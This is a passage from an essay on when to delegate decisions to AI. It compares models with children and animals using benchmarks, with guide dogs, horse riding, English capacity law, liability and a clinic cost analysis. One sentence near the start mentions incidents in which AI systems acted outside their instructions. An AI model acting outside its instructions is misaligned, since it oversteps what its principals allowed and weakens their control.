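LeCun has recently conceded more to language models. In March 2026, he said that they were becoming very good at writing code and would probably become useful in many more areas, but would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In June, he said that better language models might be one path forward, though a slow one, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s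 A.I. Race* (2026). A month later, Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he considered language models a dead end. His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which are meant to learn from the real world, predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he still does not fear that AI will wipe out humanity, even after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions.

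### Turing's child machine

Comparing AI with a child need not be a criticism. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that researchers build a machine with a mind like a child's and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. He did not think the machine would need legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education was possible as long as teacher and pupil could communicate. LeCun, by contrast, thinks that language alone teaches a machine too little about the world.

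Researchers have since tried giving models something like a child's experience. *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, describes two such projects. In BabyLM, which began in 2023, researchers trained models on about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered, and the models learned syntax. The more recent EgoBabyVLM challenge used about a thousand hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and toddlers. Current models did much worse with this video than with tidy, edited data, whereas a baby may recognise a new object after seeing it once or twice.

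So far, Turing's plan has worked better for grammar than for the physical world. But these projects mostly measure how efficiently a system learns. A program that needs a million examples to learn a task may still do it very well, and someone deciding whether to delegate the task has more reason to care about how well the program does it than how efficiently it learned.

### Tests from animal research

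Comparative psychologists have long studied what animals understand without using language. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapts their methods to test AI. An AI agent has to solve problems based on animal experiments in a small simulated arena with seven classes of objects. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition, used these tests.

According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the tests covered ten categories of animal cognition, and even the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in all but three: food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity (a sense of number). In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tested newer agents, including Dreamer-v3, on 900 tasks.

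These results provide little evidence for or against LeCun's claim. The published comparison was with a child, so it did not show where a cat would rank. The agents, which learned by trial and error to move around an arena, were also quite different from today's language models. The competition is better evidence that skill at particular games did not give the AI of that time the flexibility of a young child.

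### The same questions for models and children

Children and AI models can answer the same questions about pictures, which makes them easier to compare. In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) showed people and models an everyday object changing in colour, size, number or orientation, or turning into its mirror image. The person or model had to identify the kind of change, say exactly how the object had changed, and then choose which of three pictures showed the same change happening to a different object. The researchers tested 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, who each completed ten trials.

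The strongest model, OpenAI's o1, did worse than the children on number and reflection. Several models beat the children at recognising that an object had rotated or changed colour, but often could not apply the change to a new object. In their weaker areas, the models failed even when Yiu and colleagues told them the correct rule. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

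*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 388 questions that require little language. In one, the solver follows tangled lines to find which bin a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core should each go into. In another, the solver counts the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2 per cent.

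Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school and the test was short, so the comparison with six-year-olds is rough. The gap between the models and the adults, who answered every question, is much more reliable.

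Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn images into words. A person follows the line from the plastic cup with a finger or their eyes. The model describes the line as going left, then down, then along the bottom, and switches to another line where two cross.

*ResVision* (2026) suggests that much of the problem lies in how the model receives images. It resizes images differently and lets the model inspect details without losing the surrounding context. The last two columns of the table give the average scores of four models on the same questions, without and with these changes.

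| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Four models, shown the pictures directly | The same four with ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 92.3 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Recognising patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 64.1 | 90.4 |
| Perceiving space | 94.7 | 53.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 50.7 |

Over all 388 questions, the four models' average rises from about 44 to about 72 per cent. People who uploaded pictures in the ordinary way would have seen the weaker performance, although the models could do much better. On following lines, the models' score improves by only 11 points and stays far below the adults' score.

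The gap was even larger in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of 17 tasks with five questions each. One task is to count the separate connected shapes in a picture. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6 per cent) and Claude Fable 5 answered 3 (3.5 per cent), while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 got 2 right without seeing the pictures, so Claude's 3 is hardly better than guessing. Three people is a very small sample, but the lowest human score was 94.1 per cent, so a larger sample is unlikely to change the conclusion.

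The broadest comparison with children gives a more mixed result. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, visual patterns, mental rotation and what characters in stories believe or feel. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly. But all the models were close to chance on mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated copy of a shape from a mirror image.

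Tan and colleagues resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, and the *ResVision* results suggest that this may have made the models look worse than they are. OpenAI has also released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, since these comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now take only months to master tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years. The visual failures were real for the models these groups tested in 2026, but later models may not share them.

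### Can AI plan?

Planning matters more to delegation than rotating shapes does, because people increasingly ask AI to plan as well as answer questions. Each step in a plan has to be possible by the time it comes. Suppose the skin clinic wants an extra session on Saturday. A plan that books a room, a nurse and eight biopsies may read well, but it is useless if the sterile instruments don't arrive until Monday.

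In 2024, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models cannot produce reliable plans on their own, because they can write something that resembles a plan but cannot guarantee that its steps will work together. He proposed pairing them with a checker, a separate program that tests each plan against the rules of the situation and reports any errors. The model then revises the plan until the checker finds no errors. For the clinic, the checker would hold the delivery dates and staff rotas, and it would reject the Saturday session until the model moved it or found other instruments.

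Such a checker can enforce only the rules people give it. If the clinic left out the rule that the nurse cannot perform biopsies alone, the plan would pass the check and then fail on the day. The checker also cannot determine whether an extra session is a better use of money than a second dermatologist. So Kambhampati's proposal still needs people who know what makes a plan workable and what the plan is for.

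Some of the newest results are hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that AI cannot plan. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then act on them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

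The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the fairer basis for comparing companies' models. The other set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work instead of starting again. The run cost $19,000. Much of the 37-point difference seems to come from memory, one of the four abilities that LeCun said AI lacked. Software around the model can evidently supply some memory, although keeping notes during a game takes much less of it than remembering a patient for ten years.

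On 96 per cent of levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan moves. This looks a lot like building a model of a small world and predicting the results of actions in it, which LeCun says language models can't do properly.

He could fairly reply that these worlds are tiny and abstract and have exact rules. Kambhampati's claim also partly holds, because a game provides some of the checking he wants from an external program. When the player makes a bad move, the next screen shows the result, but the clinic would not find out that its plan had failed until eight patients were in the waiting room. ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can plan well when it can try things and see what happens, but it is weaker evidence about plans that have to be right the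 first time.

Performance at games also reveals little about how long AI can keep working on a practical job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure does not show how the model would do on a job that takes a person a month.

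Someone who delegates work would also want better than even odds. Suppose a project consists of five 16-hour tasks that must all succeed, and the model has a 50 per cent chance at each. If failures are independent, it completes the project about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Checking each task and repeating those that fail would greatly improve the odds, but only if somebody can recognise a failure.

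### Why there is no single ladder

The formula that Tan and colleagues give for scoring the children, known as the Rasch model, makes clear what a single ladder of ability would require. It gives each child an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that the child answers correctly is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

Suppose an addition question has a difficulty of 0 and a fractions question a difficulty of 2. A child with an ability (θ) of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of getting the addition right and a 27 per cent chance with the fractions. A child with a higher θ has a better chance at both. Now suppose a machine gets the addition right 60 per cent of the time and the fractions 90 per cent. Its fractions score implies a θ of about 4.2, which should give it a more than 98 per cent chance with the addition, but its addition score implies a θ of only 0.4. No single value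 of θ fits both scores, so the machine has no single place on the children's scale.

These numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues did find a pattern of this kind. People were better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. Flat shapes were easier for people to rotate than three-dimensional ones, and the reverse was true for the models. Within each task, the questions that were easy for people were only slightly more likely to be easy for the models. But across the six tasks, the kinds of task that were hard for people also tended to be hard for larger and more accurate models.

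Even the best models in the visual tests often failed on different questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the six models' correct answers overlapped only weakly. If a single ability explained the results, the stronger models should have solved most of the questions the weaker ones solved, plus others.

The choice of test also affects who looks more capable. A cat would score zero on every test in this section that uses words, but we would learn little about cats from that. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warned in 2013 against judging animals by an exaggerated view of what people do. Researchers may treat a human way of solving a problem as the only real one and overlook how often people fall short of it. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, argued in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) for tests that can apply to people, animals and machines without using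 humans as the standard.

This problem arises even among people. When Yiu and colleagues stopped asking children to describe each change in words, the children became worse at choosing the right picture, because the questions had helped them think. A three-year-old's score therefore depends partly on how the researcher runs the test, just as a model's score depends on how it receives the picture.

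AI systems can still fail when a test is made fairer. Chen and colleagues noted that people often solve a maze by drawing the route, so a model that has to describe the route in words may be at a disadvantage. They therefore gave 280 adapted questions to image-generating AI systems, which could draw their answers. The best system got 18.3 per cent right, and none solved a single maze. Differences in questions and scoring make this result hard to compare with the earlier ones, but letting the systems draw clearly did not remove the difficulty.

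### Decisions at which people are still more capable

People are still clearly better than general-purpose models at decisions that depend on following lines, counting objects or rotating shapes mentally. For example, a technician choosing which of six tangled cables to unplug should not rely on a chatbot's reading of a photograph. Software built for one kind of image may do much better.

LeCun is probably still right that people understand better what will happen when they make other decisions in the physical world, but the evidence is weaker. The results from the simulated arena are old, and the baby videos are better evidence of how models learn than of what a finished system can do. People's advantage on projects that take a person weeks is plausible but hasn't been measured. For example, someone who has already opened two clinics knows things about opening a third that no test in this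 section covers.

It is no longer safe to say that AI is generally less capable than people at school mathematics or unfamiliar abstract games. The claim is already false for many repeated predictions, where simple formulas do better than experts. LeCun himself accepts that language models are very good at writing code.

The skin clinic's work is mostly reading letters, so a cat's understanding of the physical world matters little there. But suppose a family doctor includes a sketch of a patient's back, with five moles and a line from one of them to the words "growing fast". A general-purpose model that confuses lines where they cross could link the warning to the wrong mole. The dermatologist would be unlikely to make that mistake if she looked at the sketch, but she has time to read only six letters a week.

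## What do we let animals and children decide, and does it carry over to AI?

A guide dog can't read or add fractions, but its owner trusts it to decide whether it is safe for them to step off a kerb. Parents let a child choose her clothes years before they let her choose her school. The dog and the child don't have to be as capable as the people who delegate to them. So even if AI were no more intelligent than a dog, that alone would not be a reason to withhold every decision from it. Whether to delegate a decision to it would depend on which decisions people leave to dogs and children, and on the precautions they take.

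### How a guide dog learns to refuse a command

The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* describes how owner and dog divide the work of crossing a road. The owner listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that are turning or running a red light, and stays where it is if crossing isn't safe. Trainers call this refusal "intelligent disobedience".

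In Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the dog trainer Pat Miller describes how guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. The trainer first rewards the dog for moving forward on command until it does this reliably. Next, the trainer puts a barrier or a ditch in the way, gives the same command, and rewards the dog before it takes a step. The trainer touches the obstacle so that the dog connects it with the reward for staying still, then encourages the dog to find a way round. Later, the trainer adds narrow passages and traffic. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes other staged hazards, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly. According to Miller, guide-dog trainers find that the dogs still obey "forward" when the path is clear.

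Some of these judgements are subtle. A dog can walk under a branch that would hit its owner in the face, so it has to learn how low is too low for a person. Miller thinks this requires the dog to see the obstacle from the human's perspective. A small French study, whose abstract appears in Discover's *Service dogs don't understand that their owners are blind*, suggests it may not. Nine guide dogs and nine pet dogs tried to get their owners' help with food they couldn't reach. The guide dogs looked back and forth between the food and their blind owners just as the pets did with sighted owners. Seven of the guide dogs, but only two of the pets, also licked their mouths noisily. The study concluded that guide dogs don't understand that their owners cannot see, although they had learned to make a sound that gets attention.

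If that is right, a dog can protect a blind person without knowing what blindness is. Its trainers supply that knowledge. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* reports that instructors at The Seeing Eye in the 1930s wore blindfolds 24 hours a day for the first month of their own training.

Trainers also reject many dogs. According to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*, Britain's Guide Dogs charity breeds about 1,300 puppies a year. *Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior* counts 4,429 dogs that the charity withdrew because of their behaviour, most often during training. *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) covers more than 7,500 working dogs that left service between 1994 and 2013. Of these, 83 per cent left because of old age and 17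 per cent because of behaviour, mainly anxiety about their surroundings, training problems, and fear or aggression.

Guide dog owners want the dog to overrule them about traffic but not about the route. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day*. The owners praised safe behaviour in traffic more than anything else, and one described a dog that twice refused to go forward because a car was indicating. But they disliked a dog that chose the route without listening to them. They had good reason to keep that decision, since the visually impaired people in *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision* found dogs useful for reaching something nearby but not for distant destinations. *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs* (Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues, 2001) found that neither partner leads for long. Dogs more often started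 the action when the pair had to avoid something or step up, and the owner could then take the lead again.

The dog's most important power, refusing to cross, is also a safe one to give it, because if it refuses when the road is clear, its owner loses only a few seconds. The skin clinic could similarly let its software hold back the dermatologist's signed list whenever a letter near the bottom mentions a drug that suppresses the immune system, but not let it reorder the list. If the software held the list by mistake, she would spend an extra minute reading.

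### The horse and rider as a model for shared control

Engineers have used the horse as a model for automation. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) asks the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park while trying to read a map. The cyclist has to keep stopping, but a policeman on horseback can look away because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel through the saddle and reins what it is doing.

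The rider can vary how much to delegate. On a loose rein the horse picks its own path, and on a tight rein the rider directs its movements closely. Flemisch and colleagues think these may be the two ends of a continuum. They contrast this with the automation in airliners of the time, where either the pilot or the computer controlled a given function. Pilots were known to ask, "What is it doing now?" In a vehicle based on the horse, a joystick would push back against the driver's hand, so that driver and vehicle could steer at once and each could detect the other's intended movements. The driver could take back control by gripping the joystick more firmly. If the vehicle could not determine its path with confidence, it would slow down and try to involve the driver again.

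Horses have carried people over dangerous ground despite what Flemisch and colleagues call their "relatively limited 'general' intelligence". The researchers conclude that vehicle designers should concentrate on the situations that matter for safety and for the vehicle's purpose, instead of pursuing human-like intelligence. This suggests that a system doesn't have to be generally intelligent before people can delegate to it.

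They do, however, require the vehicle to have a minimum of capability, intelligence and reliability, and they don't propose that it should routinely run without a human operator. They add that riding takes training and that even a good horse needs watching. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes prototypes that engineers later built, along with a rival design in which the driver delegates whole manoeuvres. The metaphor is a source of ideas and can't show that any particular vehicle is safe, but it does identify a warning sign that the skin clinic lacks. A rider on a loose rein notices when the horse hesitates, whereas the dermatologist's ranked list looks the same whether the software's assessment of a patient was high-confidence or close to a guess.

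### How the law grades competence

English law also recognizes that a person can be competent to make one decision but not another. In 1980 the government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could give contraceptive advice and treatment to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords ruled against her by three to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide about treatment ends when the child understands enough to make up her own mind. He thought that to consent to contraception, she had to understand its moral and family implications as well as the medical facts. A girl of 14 might therefore be able to consent to stitches but not to contraception.

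What we let a child decide also depends on the consequences. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a competent child's refusal of treatment, so a child who is competent to consent to treatment may still have her refusal overruled.

An adult's competence can be specific to a particular decision, as the case of a patient known as C shows. He had paranoid schizophrenia, lived in a high-security hospital and falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon thought he would probably die without an amputation, but C refused it. In 1993 a High Court judge found that he understood the choice well enough to make it, despite his false beliefs about other things.

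The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, put this approach into law. A person fails its functional test if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision by any means. They lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes that failure. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Assessors must presume that people have capacity, and must not treat someone as incapable merely because their decision is unwise.

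### The functional test applied to software

Suppose the skin clinic wants a language model to decide whether to give a patient an early appointment. According to the last line of her letter, she is about to start an immunosuppressant.

Understanding comes first, including understanding the likely consequences of deciding either way. An assessor might ask a person to explain these in his own words. A language model can explain either decision fluently, so changing the letter would be more informative. Replacing the immunosuppressant with a vitamin tablet should lower the patient's priority, but moving the sentence about the drug from the last line to the first should not affect it. This tests whether the decision depends on the right facts, which is probably as much understanding as the clinic needs.

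The second requirement, retaining the information, is easier to check. Under the Act, a person must retain it only long enough to decide, so someone who forgets the conversation by evening can still have capacity. A model may have the whole letter available when it decides. But if other software first shortens the letter and leaves out the drug, the model fails this requirement, and the assessor can find the fault by reading the shortened version.

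The requirement to use or weigh the information is harder to apply to a model. Whether a patient at high risk of cancer goes before one in severe pain depends on k, the weight given to pain, and a model can calculate with any k. The Act lets a person set his own weights because the life in question is his, so C was entitled to care more about his foot than a surgeon would. The software doesn't bear the consequences of its decisions, and the patients never asked it to apply its own values. The clinic therefore needs to know whether the model uses the weights that the staff chose, which the functional test doesn't check.

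The last step is communication, and the law sets a low bar for it so that assessors don't dismiss a person who can only blink. An adult who speaks clearly usually understands a good deal, but clear language from a language model is almost no evidence of understanding, because it may be the model's most developed ability.

The test's assumptions are also wrong for a delegate. The law presumes that adults have capacity because wrongly taking away their decisions seriously harms them. A program suffers no comparable harm if the clinic refuses to use it, so its supplier should have to show that it is competent. The clinic also has no reason to tolerate a program's unwise decisions about other people's health.

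One good interview wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the software handles 100 test letters without a mistake. If its true error rate were 3 per cent, it would still pass about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the clinic can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At 120 letters a week, that would be three or four weekly errors. The functional test helps by focusing on one decision at a time, but to estimate how often the software will get that decision wrong, the clinic needs something more like a long driving test than an interview.

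### Children who act for someone else

Under the common law, a child needs less capacity to act on another person's behalf than to make a binding contract of her own. If a girl of 15 agrees to buy an expensive racing bicycle for herself on credit, she can often escape the contract, because the law protects minors from their own bargains. But if her mother authorises her to buy it in the mother's name, the contract is between the mother and the shop. The girl's age doesn't release the mother, who bears the risk of having picked a poor delegate.

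This rule settles who has to pay, and it doesn't imply that 15-year-olds are good judges of bicycles. But it shows that the law can accommodate a delegate of limited competence if a competent person is responsible for what the delegate does. The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White would extend the idea to software, which they see as an agent acting for a principal. *Tool or Colleague* objects to one step in their argument. Pretending that a shopping program "wants" a bargain may help to predict what it will do, but doesn't make it somebody who acts for you. A child, by contrast, can agree to do an errand and know whose errand it is. For the shop, though, it may be enough that the person who sent the program has to honour the purchase.

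### Who answers for the animal, and who for the robot

Harm raises the same problem as contracts. John Danaher, who defends the comparison with animals in *Are robots like animals* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), imagines a horse that breaks loose and runs through a farmers' market. Legal systems commonly make the owner pay, some even if the owner did nothing wrong (strict liability) and others only if the owner was careless. In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed treating semi-autonomous machines the same way, making owners liable for negligent supervision. An owner could not escape liability by saying that the machine had acted by itself, any more than the horse's owner could.

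Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, argues more broadly in *The New Breed* (2021) that robots make more sense as a supplement to people than as replacements for them. People have long used animals this way, for work, war and company, because animals can do things that people can't. In an interview reproduced in ISPR's *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, she says that robots offer nothing close to human care but can soothe people where therapy animals can't go.

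Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals have something in common but find the analogy misleading. They argue that animals suffer while robots do not and will not, so we can't infer anything about the moral status of robots from that of animals. If cruelty to robots turned out to make people crueller to one another, they think a response would be justified, but it need not be giving robots rights, since designers could instead build robots that don't appear to suffer. On liability, they point out that a horse's owner only trains it, whereas people create the whole robot and have "complete knowledge" of its circuits. They would still hold manufacturers liable, but on the ground that robots are products with some unpredictability.

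Danaher replies that no one has complete knowledge of a robot, because large teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque even to experts. He also doubts that the line between natural and artificial matters, because people have bred domestic animals for generations. He seems right on both points, and more clearly so for a language model, whose programmers write the training procedure but not the decisions that result. But Johnson and Verdicchio's conclusion doesn't depend on complete knowledge. A manufacturer can be liable for a product it only partly understands, and selling the product without fully understanding it may be part of what it did wrong.

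Some philosophers would go further and hold the machine itself partly responsible. *Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) discusses John Sullins's comparison of robots with guide dogs. Sullins observed that people praise a guide dog as well as its trainer. He suggested that responsibility is shared across a network that includes the breeder, the trainer, the owner and the dog, and that a robot able to act on reasons could belong to such a network too. Balogh agrees about the dog but not the robot, arguing that a dog has dispositions of its own before anyone trains it, while everything in a machine's behaviour comes from people, even when it learns.

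That is a doubtful place to draw the line. People didn't shape a wolf's dispositions, but nobody holds it morally responsible for killing a sheep. And when a guide dog leads its owner into danger, the school may retrain or withdraw it, but doesn't expect it to justify what it did. People praise a dog to encourage and thank it, which they can do without believing that it could be answerable for its actions. Balogh's practical worry is more convincing. If machines could carry part of the blame, someone who killed their spouse by hijacking the spouse's self-driving car might shift some of the blame onto the car.

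In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that a self-driving car has a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but denies that it acts independently of people. He sees its driving as a collaboration in which humans start, supervise and manage what the car does, so he holds them responsible. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, similarly assigns responsibility to the people who delegate to AI systems and those who design them.

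Nyholm's account is most convincing when the supervisor could have noticed the problem and acted on it. It fits a rider who can feel the horse and pull on the reins better than it fits the dermatologist, who officially supervises 120 decisions but has time to review only six. Blaming her for the other 114 may be unfair, and if nobody else can fairly be held responsible for them, the clinic has a responsibility gap.

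### Where the comparison breaks down

People know from generations of experience roughly how dogs go wrong. Nearly every owner whom Craigon and colleagues interviewed could name something that distracted their dog, such as food or other dogs, and one had learned to control the problem by voice. Dogs also have a reason to be careful, since a car that hits the owner will probably hit the dog. A program isn't harmed when it puts a patient in the wrong place on a list. Its weaknesses are also harder to guess, because a model can answer every question on a mathematics test and still confuse a shape with its mirror image. The clinic can find such faults by testing, but the next version of the software may have different ones.

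Children differ from animals and AI systems because they are expected to become independent. Parents let a child manage her pocket money even though they would spend it better, partly so that she learns and partly because she will one day run her own life. This justifies giving her decisions slightly beyond her present competence. A clinic has no duty to let its booking program learn by making mistakes with patients. The program is more like a guide dog, which works under supervision for its whole career. But unlike a dog or a child, software can change overnight when its maker releases an update. If the clinic has tested the March version and allowed it to order routine referrals, it should repeat the tests before letting the April version do the same.

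Moral status limits what people may do to make an animal safe. Trainers once walked guide dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop, but most now use rewards. Danaher mentions the neuroscientist José Delgado, who put electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped its charge by radio. Such devices could give owners much tighter control of their animals, and Danaher thinks we don't require them mainly because they would be cruel. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right that machines can't suffer, the clinic may put its software through thousands of simulated emergencies, interrupt it at any moment and delete it after one bad error. That would make software a safer delegate than an animal of equal ability. Danaher would judge from a machine's behavior whether it can suffer, so on his view this freedom might not last.

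Unlike dogs or children, an AI program can be copied, so a single fault can affect every place that uses it. Suppose 1,000 clinics each employ an assistant to sort letters, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being someone who skips the last line. About ten clinics will have the problem, and almost certainly fewer than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 use copies of one program, which has a 1 per cent chance of the same fault. The expected number of affected clinics is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the fault and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Copying also has a benefit, because one correction can repair every copy, whereas a guide-dog school has to start again with each puppy.

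Finally, a breeder who sells a puppy can't change its temperament a year later. The company that supplies the clinic's software may be able to alter it every month, compare its results across hundreds of hospitals and switch it off remotely, none of which the dermatologist can do. Under the rule that Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed, the clinic would be liable for negligent supervision. That is reasonable if the staff ignored repeated warnings, but much less so if an update changed the ranking without their knowledge. In that case the company had more control than any horse owner has, and Johnson and Verdicchio's comparison with a manufactured product is the better guide to who should pay.

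## When does handing a decision to a limited system pay?

Whoever bears the consequences of a system's mistakes will want to know whether the savings from delegation outweigh the harm. A system that makes more mistakes than a person can still be worth using, because people's time is valuable and many mistakes do little harm.

Suppose the skin clinic has to decide how long each follow-up appointment should last. A nurse who reads the notes chooses badly in 5 per cent of cases, and her time costs £20 a decision. A program chooses badly in 10 per cent of cases and costs £1. If a bad choice costs the clinic L pounds, the average cost of a decision is 20 + 0.05L for the nurse and 1 + 0.10L for the program. The program saves £19 each time but adds one error in every 20 decisions, so delegation pays if

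L < 19 / 0.05 = £380.

An appointment of the wrong length probably costs much less than that, so the clinic should use the program even though it makes twice as many mistakes as the nurse. The threshold rises as the gap between the two error rates narrows. If the program were wrong in only 7 per cent of cases, using it would save money as long as an error cost less than £950. Simple formulas often predict more accurately than people, and if the program made fewer mistakes than the nurse, it would be the better choice however much an error cost.

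### Rare failures and mistakes people can undo

Now suppose that once in 1,000 decisions the program cancels another patient's urgent biopsy while rearranging the diary, at a cost of £100,000. This adds an average of £100 to the cost of each decision, far more than the £19 the program saves. The table gives the average cost of a decision.

| Cost of an ordinary error | Nurse | Program | Program with the rare failure |
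|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £22.50 | £6 | £106 |
| £200 | £30 | £21 | £121 |
| £380 | £39 | £39 | £139 |
| £1,000 | £70 | £101 | £201 |

Once the rare failure is included, the program costs more than the nurse, however much an ordinary error costs. Even if ordinary errors cost nothing, the program would cost £101 a decision and the nurse £20. But the rare failure raises the program's error rate only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, so a report on its accuracy would hardly show the difference.

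Testing for such failures takes a long time. The program can save money only if it cancels a biopsy less than once in about 5,300 decisions (19/100,000). To be 95 per cent confident of that, the clinic would need to see about 15,800 decisions in a row without a cancelled biopsy, which would take two and a half years at 120 decisions a week. It would be quicker to let the program set the length of appointments but not cancel them. The £380 threshold would then apply again, even though the program would be no more accurate.

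Being able to undo a mistake can matter as much as avoiding it. Suppose the clinic also uses the program to choose which test each patient has before a visit, where an unnoticed error costs £1,000, well above the threshold. Three patients in four query the mistake when the letter arrives, and the clinic corrects it for £40. An error then costs 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1,000 = £280 on average, whether the program or the nurse made it. At that average, the program costs £29 a decision and the nurse £34, so delegation pays.

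An average can also hide decisions that the clinic should keep. Suppose an error costs £100 in nine cases out of ten and £2,000 in the tenth. The average is £290, which is under the threshold, and giving every case to the program costs less than giving every case to the nurse (£30 per case against £34.50). But if the program takes the £100 cases and the nurse takes the £2,000 cases, the average cost per case falls to £21.90. This works only if someone can tell the two kinds of case apart before assigning them.

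### Comparative advantage

The nurse was better than the program at choosing appointments, but the clinic was still right to delegate the task because her time was valuable. This is an example of comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work that requires it to give up the least, even if one party is better at everything.

Suppose the clinic has ten hours of the dermatologist's time and ten hours of a clerk's time for running a program. In an hour, the dermatologist can correctly sort 20 letters or correctly diagnose 10 sets of photographs. The clerk and program can manage 18 letters or 2 sets of photographs. The dermatologist is better at both tasks, but diagnosing one set of photographs takes her as long as sorting two letters, whereas it takes the clerk and program as long as sorting nine.

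If the program and the dermatologist each divide their time equally between letters and photographs, the clinic gets 190 letters and 60 sets of photographs right. If the program sorts letters for all ten hours, and the dermatologist spends nine hours on photographs and one on letters, the clinic gets 200 letters and 90 sets right. Both totals rise even though the dermatologist, who is better than the program at sorting letters, spends less time sorting them. So the more capable decider should not always decide, even if all that matters is the number of correct decisions.

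The argument gives people limited protection because it assumes that the program's time is limited, and a program that needs no clerk can run as many copies as the clinic will pay for. The dermatologist's time would still be limited, so she should use it where she improves most on the program. If programs became better than her at every task and cost almost nothing to run, comparative advantage would no longer guarantee her any decisions.

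People also have to divide the work by what they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees some features of a case and a machine that has access to others. The person treats cases that look the same to her as one category. If she expects the machine to do better than she would across that category, she delegates every case in it and doesn't review the results.

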